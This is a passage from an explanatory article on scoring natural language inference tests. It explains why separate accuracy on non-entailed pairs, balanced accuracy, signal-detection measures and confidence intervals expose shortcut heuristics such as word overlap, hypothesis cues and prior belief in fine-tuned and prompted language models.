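# Non-entailment accuracy as a test of comprehension in natural language inference

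## What an inference test asks, and how to score its two classes

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the *hypothesis*, follows from another, the *premise*, which is taken as given. Computer scientists have worked on the task since about 2000, for many years under the name "recognizing textual entailment", and they value it as a measure of language understanding. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) gives the usual reason, which is that translation and dialogue also depend on meaning but involve other hard problems, such as generating structured output. An NLI item requires a good representation of what the two sentences mean, and then only a choice among a few labels.

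The argument assumes that a program has no easier way to reach the right label. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives reason to doubt this. On pairs whose hypothesis reuses the premise's words, four models with good scores on a standard NLI test were nearly always right when the hypothesis followed from the premise, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when it did not. A single accuracy figure would obscure this difference.

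### The three labels and the two main datasets

Most NLI datasets use three labels. In *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) explained the labels to their workers with the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field" and one sample hypothesis for each label.

| Label | Hypothesis | Given the caption, the hypothesis is |
|---|---|---|
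| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. | definitely true |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | possibly true |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. | definitely false |

"Definitely" here means certain by everyday standards, not logically certain. Workers were told to use the caption and what they knew about the world. The instructions also implied that both sentences describe the same scene. Without that assumption, the pets on the couch could be different pets, and the third pair would be neutral.

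The caption comes from the instructions for the Stanford NLI corpus, or SNLI. Bowman and colleagues showed captions, without the photographs, to about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked them to write three sentences per caption, one for each label. This produced 570,152 pairs. Captions describe concrete, visible scenes and hardly ever involve time, belief or possibility, which is one reason Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI). They used the same method but drew the premises from ten genres of American English, including telephone calls, travel guides, government documents and fiction. MNLI has 433,000 pairs. In both corpora the three labels are almost equally common, because workers had to write one hypothesis of each kind. Four other workers then labelled each pair in the test portions, and a label became official if at least three of the five people,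 counting the hypothesis's writer, had chosen it.

Researchers run these tests on two kinds of model. A *fine-tuned model* is a general language model trained further on labelled NLI pairs to assign a probability to each of the three labels. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the standard example. A *prompted model* receives the question in words and replies in words, without this extra training. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026), fine-tuned models generally reach human accuracy on unseen pairs from the corpus they were trained on, but lose accuracy on pairs from other sources.

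A fine-tuned model always produces a label, but a prompted model may reply with something that is neither yes nor no. If every reply except "yes" counts as a rejection, a model that produces only gibberish gets full marks on the pairs where the hypothesis does not follow. It is safer to count unclear replies as wrong, as Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) did in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, a test of yes/no questions about words such as "probably" and "might".

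### From three labels to two classes

To judge comprehension, researchers often need to know only whether the hypothesis follows. They then merge "neutral" and "contradiction" into one class, *non-entailment*. This loses some information, but the distinction between the two labels was never very clear.

Bowman and colleagues illustrated the problem using a premise about a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a hypothesis about a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The pair is a contradiction if both sentences report the same event, but neutral if they may report two events. The hypothesis does not follow under either reading, so the merged label is the same. The workers who labeled SNLI also agreed least on neutral pairs. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

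McCoy and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with the premise "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis "The actor helped the judge". Strictly, the pair is neutral, since the two may have helped each other. But readers of the premise will normally assume that the help went one way, which makes the pair a contradiction by the looser standard of NLI labelling. McCoy and colleagues therefore gave their test pairs only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. Merging neutral and contradiction does not settle disputes between entailment and neutral, however. For example, "A tourist visited New York" entails "A tourist visited the city" only if the city is New York, so the correct label is still in doubt.

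A model that outputs entailment, neutral and contradiction needs a rule for reducing them to entailment and non-entailment. McCoy and colleagues took the label with the highest probability and counted neutral and contradiction as non-entailment. Another rule is to add the neutral and contradiction probabilities first. If a model gives entailment 0.40, neutral 0.35 and contradiction 0.25, its answer is entailment under the first rule but non-entailment under the second, by 0.60 to 0.40. The choice made little difference in their experiments, because the models almost always put more than half the probability on one label. Training the models on two labels from the start also gave similar results. It would still be wise to state which rule was used for a model that spreads its probability more evenly.

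Merging the labels also changes the score expected from guessing. A program that picks one of three labels at random will be right on about a third of the entailed pairs and two thirds of the non-entailed ones. So a three-label model that scores 67% on non-entailed pairs may be doing no better than chance.

### The scores

Let *p* be the share of a test set's pairs that are truly entailed. The measures are then:

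- **Entailment accuracy**, E = entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment" ÷ all entailed pairs.
- **Non-entailment accuracy**, N = non-entailed pairs that the model labels as anything else ÷ all non-entailed pairs.
- **Overall accuracy**, A = all correctly labelled pairs ÷ all pairs.
- **Majority-class baseline** = the larger of p and 1 − p. This is the score for always giving the more frequent label.
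- **Balanced accuracy** = (E + N) / 2.
- **Worse-class accuracy** = the smaller of E and N.

Overall accuracy is the two class accuracies weighted by class size. In a test of T pairs there are pT entailed pairs, of which the model gets EpT right, and (1 − p)T non-entailed pairs, of which it gets N(1 − p)T right. Adding these and dividing by T gives

A = pE + (1 − p)N.

The test's builder chooses p, so a model's overall accuracy can differ between two tests even if its accuracy on each class is the same. The formula gives balanced accuracy when p is one half.

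The baseline, meaning the accuracy from always giving the most common label, usually gets too little attention. Bowman and colleagues reduced the labels in SNLI and an older dataset, SICK, to entailment and non-entailment, then ran a simple program that measured how many edits would turn one sentence into the other. It scored 71.9% on SNLI and 65.4% on SICK. Always answering "non-entailment" scores 66% on SNLI and 71% on SICK, so on SICK the program did worse than a constant answer. With all three labels, the baselines drop to about 34% for SNLI and 36% for MNLI, so an accuracy of 60% may be respectable with three labels but useless with two.

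### One test set and three models

In a hypothetical test, three models classify 1,000 pairs, 700 entailed and 300 non-entailed. The *constant* model always answers "entailment". The *lopsided* model is right on 90% of the entailed pairs and 30% of the non-entailed ones. The *even* model is right on 72% of each class.

| | Constant | Lopsided | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on 700 entailed pairs | 700 | 630 | 504 |
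| Correct on 300 non-entailed pairs | 0 | 90 | 216 |
| Entailment accuracy | 100% | 90% | 72% |
| Non-entailment accuracy | 0% | 30% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy | 70% | 72% | 72% |
| Majority-class baseline | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 60% | 72% |
| Worse-class accuracy | 0% | 30% | 72% |
| F1 score for entailment | 0.824 | 0.818 | 0.783 |
| Pairs answered "entailment" | 100% | 84% | 59% |

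The lopsided and even models have the same overall accuracy, only two points above that of a program that ignores its input. With the class sizes reversed, to 300 entailed and 700 non-entailed, the even model still scores 72% but the lopsided model falls to 48%, so the tie depended on the original class sizes.

The F1 row is misleading because it ranks these three models exactly backwards, with the constant model on top. F1, a common summary score in machine learning, combines the share of entailed pairs that the model finds with the share of its "entailment" answers that are right. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) traced the problem to the formula for F1, which leaves out correct rejections. In NLI, these are the non-entailed pairs that the model got right, which are the results at issue here.

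Collot and colleagues argued for balanced accuracy as a way to choose an automatic judge that estimates how often some behaviour occurs in the output of language models, and their argument also applies to NLI. They wanted a measure that does not depend on the class mix, treats both classes alike, and reflects how well a judge separates them. Balanced accuracy meets all three requirements. It is a rescaling of Youden's J, an older statistic from medical testing, which in NLI terms equals E + N − 1. The lopsided model answers "entailment" on 90% of entailed pairs and 70% of non-entailed pairs, so its J is 0.20. A J of 0.20 means that if the true share of entailed pairs rose by ten percentage points, the model's share of "entailment" answers would rise by only two. The constant model has a J of 0 and the even model 0.44.

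The accuracies on the two classes can be combined by averaging them, which gives balanced accuracy, or by taking the lower one. Collot and colleagues wanted a single number because, with a pair of numbers, people can dispute which of two judges is better when each wins on one. Hasan and colleagues also wanted one number but chose the minimum, which they call the "floor", because most of the 29 models they tested leaned toward yes or toward no, and an average can hide that. For example, a model with accuracies of 90% and 30% has the same balanced accuracy as a model with 60% on both classes, but its floor is 30% rather than 60%. The floor is also easy to interpret, at least on yes/no questions, where a constant answer scores 0%, a coin toss 50% and a competent model close to 100%.

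The minimum also has drawbacks. A model that scores 30% on both classes has the same minimum as the lopsided model, although it is doing something much stranger by getting most answers wrong in both classes. And when a model's true accuracy is equal on both classes, chance will usually make one measured score lower than the other, and the minimum is that lower score. Neither summary is a good substitute for E and N side by side when a reader has to decide whether a score reflects comprehension. Collot and colleagues' worry about two numbers applies to the separate task of choosing the best model.

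### What overall accuracy guarantees about the non-entailed class

Many published results give only A. It is still possible to work out how bad N could be, by assuming the worst and assigning every error to the non-entailed class. The errors make up a share 1 − A of all pairs. The non-entailed class makes up 1 − p. If all the errors fall there, the share of that class with a wrong label is (1 − A) / (1 − p), and so

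N ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / (1 − p) = (A − p) / (1 − p),

or simply N ≥ 0 when A is below p. The same result follows from the weighting formula with E set to its maximum of 1.

In the example, an overall accuracy of 72% is compatible with any non-entailment accuracy from 6.7% to 100%. A model with that score makes 280 errors. If all of them are on the 300 non-entailed pairs, it gets only 20 of those pairs right, or 6.7%. At the other extreme, it could get all 300 non-entailed pairs right and 420 of the 700 entailed ones. An overall accuracy of 90% would guarantee a non-entailment accuracy of at least 67%.

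The bound is much stronger on SNLI and MNLI, where about a third of the pairs are entailed. An overall accuracy of 90% on these tests guarantees a non-entailment accuracy of at least 85%, even if the 90% is a three-label score, because merging neutral and contradiction can only turn errors into correct answers. The same calculation guarantees only 70% accuracy on entailment, the smaller class.

Models could do well on MNLI and still fail badly on the non-entailed pairs of McCoy and colleagues because high overall accuracy guarantees a minimum accuracy on the non-entailed class as a whole, but not necessarily on each kind of pair within it. If one kind makes up a share s of the test and overall accuracy is A, the minimum accuracy on that kind is 1 − (1 − A) / s, or zero if that is negative. For example, if s is 5% and A is 90%, the errors make up 10% of the test, so they could include every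 pair of that kind. Only a test with many such pairs, scored separately, would reveal the failure.

### Sensitivity and response bias

A model with low non-entailment accuracy may be poor at telling the two classes apart, or it may tell them apart fairly well but tend to answer "entailment" when the case is unclear. Psychologists met the same problem in experiments where people report whether they heard a faint tone, and they handle it with signal detection theory. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) set out the method in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*.

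The theory assumes that each pair produces some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the judge answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold, the *criterion*. Entailed pairs produce more evidence on average than non-entailed pairs, but the two distributions overlap. *Sensitivity* is the distance between the distributions. *Response bias* is the placement of the criterion, and lowering the criterion produces more "yes" answers to both classes.

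Two rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate H is the share of entailed pairs that the model labels "entailment", which is simply E. The false-alarm rate F is the share of non-entailed pairs that it labels "entailment", which is 1 − N. Let z(x) be the point on the standard normal curve with a share x of the area to its left, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

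A d′ of 0 means no ability to separate the classes. A c of 0 means no bias, and a negative c means a bias toward answering "entailment".

For the lopsided model, H is 0.90 and F is 0.70. The normal curve gives z(0.90) = 1.28 and z(0.70) = 0.52, so d′ = 0.76 and c = −0.90. For the even model, H is 0.72 and F is 0.28, so d′ = 1.17 and c = 0. The lopsided model is worse at separating the classes and is also strongly biased.

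The formulas can also separate the effect of bias from that of weaker sensitivity. If the even model had the lopsided model's criterion but kept its own sensitivity, its entailment accuracy would rise to 93% and its non-entailment accuracy would drop from 72% to 37%. Bias therefore accounts for about 35 of the 42 points that separate the two models on the non-entailed class, and weaker sensitivity accounts for about 7. (Taking the steps in the other order gives nearly the same split.) Without its bias toward "entailment", the lopsided model would score about 65% on each class, and its overall accuracy would fall from above 70% to about 65%, which is below the majority-class baseline.

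This effect changes both summary scores in the table. When the even model's criterion moved, its balanced accuracy fell from 72% to 65% and its worse-class accuracy from 72% to 37%, although d′ did not change. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that proportion correct and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate both mix sensitivity with bias. The floor is better understood as a measure of performance than as the measure of competence that Hasan and colleagues present, because a biased model with real ability can score very low on it.

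This separation assumes that the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both classes. Otherwise, d′ will itself change with the bias. Yes/no answers cannot confirm this assumption, but graded answers, such as confidence ratings, can test it. There is a fair amount of support for it in people who judge arguments. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, pooled 22 studies in which 993 people rated their confidence that a conclusion followed, and found no systematic departure from the equal-spread model. An analyst can run a similar check on a fine-tuned NLI model by using the probability it gives to "entailment" as a rating.

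For language models, the evidence comes from related tasks. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied the two measures to models' decisions about whether to call a software tool. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had similar balanced accuracies (0.65 and 0.64), but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples. Dong and colleagues also shifted models' criteria by altering their internal activations, and then by training models on copies altered in this way. The training did not significantly change sensitivity.

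The criterion also depends on the prompt. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models had to say whether a text came from an AI, and the prompt stated what share of the texts did. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved c toward "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model was already giving the same answer to nearly every text. Across all 72, c moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14, but the change in d′ was statistically reliable in 28 of them, so the two measures are well but not perfectly separated. Reports of c for a prompted model should include the prompt.

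A value of c also does not carry over from one test set to another. Dong and colleagues warn that a criterion estimated from yes/no labels is relative to the benchmark's mix of examples. For example, if every hypothesis in an NLI test reuses the premise's words, a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match will give that answer every time. Its d′ and c will then be identical to those of a model that answers "entailment" regardless of the input. Telling the two models apart requires additional pairs in which the words do not match.

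Rates of exactly 0 or 1 also cause a problem, because their z is infinite. For the constant model both rates are 1, and Stanislaw and Todorov note that most researchers then take d′ to be 0. If only one rate is extreme, researchers commonly add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the size of each class, before computing the rates. Applied to the constant model on 700 and 300 pairs, this correction gives a d′ of 0.25. The model has no sensitivity, and the value is above 0 only because the classes differ in size. For a model this close to a constant answer, it is better to report the raw class accuracies.

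### How precise a class score is

When a test set splits in two, each score rests on fewer items, and the uncertainty grows accordingly. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, stresses that the sample size for a class score is the size of that class and not of the whole test. The textbook interval, the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, did poorly in Anglin's simulations, sometimes covering the true value far less often than the promised 95%. The Wilson interval was more accurate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also credits it with better coverage on small samples, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends it for right-or-wrong scores. For k correct answers out of n, the 95% Wilson interval is

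(k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)) / (n + 3.84).

Suppose a test has 250 non-entailed pairs and a model gets 75 of them right. Its non-entailment accuracy is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 24.7% to 35.9%. Another model's score of 34% would fall inside that range. Narrowing the margin to three points either way would take about 900 pairs.

In the middle of the scale, the textbook method gives nearly the same interval, 24.3% to 35.7%. The methods diverge near 0% and 100%, where models tend to score on tests of shortcuts. For a model with 0 correct out of 250, the textbook interval has no width, as if the true accuracy were certain to be zero. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.5%.

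All of this assumes the 250 pairs are independent, and often they are not. A test builder may generate many pairs from one sentence template, and a model that fails on one will tend to fail on the rest. Anglin examined a similar case, several texts by the same person, and found that accurate intervals require a smaller, "effective" sample size and a further adjustment for the number of groups. The usual correction divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 250 pairs from ten templates and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample is 43 pairs, and the interval around 30% widens to roughly 18% to 45% before the adjustment for the number of groups.

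## Which shortcuts to suspect, and what each predicts for the two classes

A *shortcut* is a rule that often gives the right label in a model's training data but isn't a valid way to infer it. An example is the rule that a hypothesis containing "nobody" contradicts its premise. Most shortcuts favour one label, so a model that relies on them will do well on that class and badly on the other. The kinds of pair it gets wrong suggest which shortcut it uses.

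### Cues in the hypothesis

SNLI and MNLI contain shortcuts mainly because of how workers wrote the hypotheses. They had to write three for each premise, for one premise after another, and the quick methods they found left patterns in the wording. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, measured which words go with which label. For entailed hypotheses, workers replaced specific words with general ones ("dog" with "animal") and exact numbers with "some" or "at least". For neutral ones, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall". For contradictions, they used negation or wrote that the people in the picture were sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The instructions probably encouraged some of this. Their sample hypotheses for a caption about two dogs in a field included "animals outdoors" under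 entailment and "to catch a stick" under neutral, and both "outdoors" and purpose clauses became signs of their respective labels.

To find out how much the cues give away, Gururangan and colleagues trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It never received a premise, so it could not compare the two sentences. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test with a neural network on ten datasets. With three labels, the accuracies on SNLI and MNLI were:

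| Test set | Majority-class baseline | Gururangan and colleagues | Poliak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| MNLI, same genres as in training | 35.4% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, other genres | 35.2% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

The network beat the majority-class baseline on six of the ten datasets. On the other four, including SICK, it gave every pair the most common label.

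Poliak and colleagues reported accuracy by class for FN+, a dataset whose builders made hypotheses by replacing a word of the premise with a possible paraphrase. The network was right on 44.2% of the entailed pairs and 76.3% of the non-entailed ones. Always giving the majority answer, "non-entailment", would score 0% and 100%, so the network gained 44 points on the entailed class and lost 24 on the non-entailed class. Poliak and colleagues concluded instead that nearly all of the gain was on the non-entailed class, because they compared the network's accuracy with each class's share of the data, 43.2% and 56.8%. The network seems to have used bad grammar as a cue for non-entailment, since a poor swap often produced an ungrammatical sentence. In samples of 50, 88% of the hypotheses it correctly labelled as entailed were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled as non-entailed.

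A hypothesis-only score describes a dataset and doesn't establish whether a model that receives both sentences uses the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues split the test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. The best of three ordinary NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy SNLI pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones, and on MNLI 87.6% and 64.1%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, which may be too strong because the scores on hard pairs are still far above chance and easy pairs may be easy for other reasons too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite later work by Srikanth and Rudinger in which models trained on both sentences did not necessarily rely on single-sentence cues.

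Current language models can use the cues but do not seem to depend on them. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, had two language models write new hypotheses for Wikipedia sentences published after 1 September 2026. Some hypotheses followed the MNLI instructions, and others followed instructions to avoid known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then tested eight other models. When they deleted all nouns, every model kept more of its above-chance performance on the MNLI-style pairs (50–75%) than on the cue-free ones (37–57%). When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept more on the cue-free pairs. On the intact cue-free pairs, however, the eight models scored 93–98%. These pairs were fairly easy, because the study included only those on which volunteers agreed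 with the intended label, but a model that depended on hypothesis cues should still have done much worse.

Negation is the most important of these cues for the two classes. In the SNLI data that Poliak and colleagues examined, "nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction. A model that has learned this cue will label negated hypotheses as non-entailed, which raises its accuracy on non-entailment and lowers its accuracy on entailed hypotheses that contain a negation. A high non-entailment score is therefore weak evidence of comprehension if most of the non-entailed hypotheses in the test contain "not" or "never".

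### Three rules about matching words

Other shortcuts compare the two sentences superficially. McCoy and colleagues defined three, each of which predicts "entailment" when a certain condition holds.

| Shortcut | Condition | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap heuristic | Every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise | The banker near the judge saw the actor → The banker saw the actor | The doctors visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctors |
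| Subsequence heuristic | The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | Angry tourists helped the lawyer → Tourists helped the lawyer | The senator near the lawyer danced → The lawyer danced |
| Constituent heuristic | The hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | Before the actor slept, the senator ran → The actor slept | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist → The actor slept |

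The conditions are nested, because a complete grammatical unit is always an unbroken run of words, and an unbroken run contains only words from the premise. "The actor slept" meets all three conditions. "The lawyer danced" is an unbroken run but not a unit of its premise, where "the lawyer" belongs to the phrase "near the lawyer" and the senator is the one who danced. "The lawyer visited the doctors" meets only the lexical overlap condition. So a model that uses the lexical overlap heuristic will get all three examples wrong, while a model that uses only the constituent heuristic will get only "The actor slept" wrong. McCoy and colleagues built their test set, HANS, around failures of these kinds.

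They also counted how often each heuristic gives the right answer in the MNLI training data:

| Heuristic | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

The conditions are nested, so the 2,158 pairs include the 1,274. Subtracting one row from the other shows that the lexical overlap heuristic is least reliable when the matching words do not form an unbroken run. In those cases, it is right for 884 pairs and wrong for 189, an accuracy of 82%.

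SNLI has a similar imbalance. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contained every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailed pairs but in only 0.2% of the others. Since the three labels are about equally common, roughly 96% of the pairs with full overlap are entailed. The likely cause is again that writers were saving time, since deleting words from a premise usually leaves a sentence that follows from it.

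### Why training leaves the rule in place

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its average loss over the training pairs. The usual loss on one pair is −ln(x), where x is the probability the model gives the correct label. The loss is 0 when x is 1 and grows without limit as x approaches 0.

Take the 2,419 MNLI pairs with full overlap and, for simplicity, merge the labels into two. A model that knows only that a third of all pairs are entailed gives "entailment" a probability of one third every time, and its average loss on these pairs is 1.02. Now suppose the model learns to give "entailment" some other probability, q, whenever all the words match. Its average loss on these pairs becomes

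L(q) = −[2,158 ln(q) + 261 ln(1 − q)] / 2,419.

The loss is lowest, at 0.34, when q = 2,158 / 2,419 = 0.89, so the shortcut has removed two thirds of it. But because 0.89 is above one half, the model now answers "entailment" for every pair with full overlap. Its accuracy on these pairs is therefore 100% for entailment and 0% for non-entailment.

To improve further, the model would have to learn what separates the 261 counterexamples from the other 2,158 pairs with full overlap, such as who did what to whom, or how "if" affects the clause after it. This is harder to learn and would improve training performance very little, because pairs with full overlap make up only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs. Removing all of their remaining loss would lower the average training loss by about 0.002, and getting the 261 counterexamples right would raise training accuracy by 0.07 percentage points.

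A model can also get that small gain in easier ways. McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 counterexamples have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can fit these by adding a second shortcut, which predicts "contradiction" whenever the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, and keeping the lexical overlap heuristic for everything else. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000 training pairs, that count against the heuristic more directly. An example is "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" with the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". A large network may memorise such pairs, which reduces the training loss without changing how it treats new ones.

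Lee and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of minimising average error, and doubt that larger models or simple fine-tuning will easily fix it. The argument shows that training puts little pressure on a model to drop the shortcut, but not every model will necessarily adopt it, since the valid rule may be almost as easy to learn for a model that already represents grammar well. McCoy and colleagues found that adding counterexamples to the training data weakened the heuristics, as the argument would predict.

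### When few words match

A model that treats matching words as a sign of entailment may also treat a lack of them as a sign of non-entailment. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, fine-tuned BERT on MNLI, ran it on all of SNLI, and grouped the pairs by overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise. The last two columns of the table show sensitivity (d′) and response bias (c), calculated from their class accuracies. A negative c is a bias toward "entailment".

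| Overlap | Entailment accuracy | Non-entailment accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.7% | 13.3% | 1.6 | −1.9 |
| 80% to under 100% | 92.9% | 83.0% | 2.4 | −0.3 |
| 60% to under 80% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| 40% to under 60% | 74.2% | 91.9% | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 20% to under 40% | 64.5% | 95.1% | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Above 0% to under 20% | 55.5% | 96.7% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| None | 61.6% | 95.2% | 2.0 | 0.7 |

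With low overlap, BERT missed almost half of the entailed pairs. A pair like "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside" shares no words, although the inference is simple. RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, had a weaker form of the same bias. In the lowest overlap group above zero, its accuracy was 68.6% on entailed pairs and 96.0% on non-entailed pairs. Overlap mainly changed which answer BERT preferred, and had less effect on how well it could separate the classes. BERT's criterion moved by almost three units between the lowest and highest overlap groups, while its sensitivity was about the same in most groups.

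The bias toward "entailment" is much stronger at full overlap than just below it, probably because one new word often reveals the contradiction, as when "two men" becomes "two women". Wrong labels may also account for some of the low accuracy at full overlap. Rajaee and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI contains noisy examples, especially in its rarer groups.

BERT seems to acquire the bias during fine-tuning. Rajaee and colleagues posed NLI to it as a fill-in-the-blank task without any NLI training. On HANS, where every pair has full overlap, it scored 57.5% on entailed pairs and 53.1% on non-entailed ones, which is near chance and shows little preference for either label. With 32 training examples, the scores were already 98.3% and 3.3%.

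### Shortcuts in large language models

Prompted models are not fine-tuned for the task, but they can still learn shortcuts from their general training. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*, tested GPT-5.1 on sets of MNLI pairs in which the three labels were equally common. When overlap was above 80%, the model answered "entailment" 43.1% of the time, although only 33.3% of the pairs were entailed. Even if it accepted every entailed pair, it must also have accepted at least about 15% of the non-entailed ones. When overlap was below 20%, it answered "entailment" 31.6% of the time, which shows little of the reverse bias seen in BERT.

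**Prior belief.** A model may answer "entailment" because it treats the hypothesis as true, whatever the premise says. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, tested this in LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They first asked each model whether the hypothesis alone was true, false or unknown. They then paired the hypothesis with a premise whose verb phrase they had replaced at random. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", while the hypothesis stayed "George Bush is a politician from Texas". Only about 10% of the altered premises still entailed their hypotheses, so "entailment" was usually wrong. The models answered "entailment" about twice as often when they had called the hypothesis true.

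McKenna and colleagues also replaced the names in each pair with other names of the same type, which leaves the correct label unchanged. With well-known replacement names, GPT-3.5's entailment accuracy fell from 92.3% to 55.3%, while the share of its "entailment" answers that were correct rose from 62.4% to 68.8%. If half of the pairs were entailed, as expected in a set that contains each entailment and its invalid reverse, these figures imply that non-entailment accuracy rose from about 44% to 75%. The original names had apparently made GPT-3.5 more likely to answer "entailment" on both classes.

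Like the cues in SNLI, prior belief allows a model to answer without the premise. *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) traces prior belief to pre-training, whereas it traces hypothesis-only cues to the NLI datasets. Removing the cues from a dataset will therefore not remove the effect of prior belief. Newer models can answer from what they know. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from 1,519 yes/no questions on biomedicine, the models kept 64–89% of their above-chance performance. This test does not measure how often knowledge overrides a premise that is present.

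**Word frequency.** "Whiskey consists chiefly of alcohol" entails "Whiskey contains alcohol", which has the more common verb, but the reverse inference fails. McKenna and colleagues found that models answer "entailment" more readily when the hypothesis has the more common verb phrase. With random premises and placeholders for the names, the three models wrongly answered "entailment" 1.6 to 2.0 times as often when the hypothesis had the more common phrase as when the premise did.

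The rule often works because general words are usually more common than specific ones, and a specific statement usually entails a general one. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found that general verbs are on average about three times as frequent as the specific verbs that fall under them. The pattern is weak in MNLI, where the hypothesis's verbs are about 5% more frequent than the premise's in entailed pairs and about 5% less frequent in the others. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on a dataset with a much stronger pattern. The model's area under the curve, a measure that does not depend on one threshold, rose from 74.0 to 85.2 on test pairs that fit the rule, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs that break it.

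**Several cues together.** Sun and colleagues also built pairs in which up to five cues favour "entailment": high overlap, high similarity in meaning, a much shorter hypothesis, a word such as "might", and the pronoun "he" for someone in a mostly male occupation. The three labels were equally common. GPT-5.1 scored 70.7% on pairs with three cues and 55.8% on pairs with all five. Extended reasoning raised these scores to 87.9% and only 57.1%. Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning scored 82.3% with three cues and 63.4% with five. On the five-cue pairs, the models made most of their errors on neutral and contradictory items, as one would expect if the cues push toward "entailment".

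The number of cues may matter less than these results suggest. Every neutral pair in the five-cue set depends on the pronoun. In one, the premise describes Alex, a constable, and the hypothesis uses "he". The official label is neutral because Alex could be a woman. Many readers would assume that "he" is Alex, particularly since the two sentences in NLI labelling are usually taken to describe the same scene. A model that makes this assumption and gets everything else right would score 67%. The models scored lower, so they made other mistakes too. But when Sun and colleagues tested the occupation cue separately, GPT-5.1 answered "neutral" only 6.3% of the time, a far larger shift than any other single cue caused. Only some of the three-cue pairs include this cue, which could explain much of the drop between the two sets.

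Cues that favour different answers can partly cancel each other out. Gemma3-27B scored 74.3% on pairs with both high similarity in meaning and low overlap, compared with 73.6% on pairs with only high similarity and 71.5% on pairs with only low overlap.

### Predictions for the two classes

The table below gives the entailment accuracy, then the non-entailment accuracy, of a model that follows only one shortcut. High overlap means that all of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise, and low overlap means that fewer than a fifth do. A dash means that the shortcut makes no prediction. Real models will be less extreme. At full overlap, for example, BERT scores 99.7% on entailment and 13.3% on non-entailment.

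| Shortcut | Answer it produces | High overlap | Low overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority class, if most pairs are entailed | Always entailment | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Majority class, if most pairs are non-entailed | Always non-entailment | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 0 / 100 on negated hypotheses | 0 / 100 on negated hypotheses |
| Negation in the premise only | Contradiction | 0 / 100 on such pairs | 0 / 100 on such pairs |
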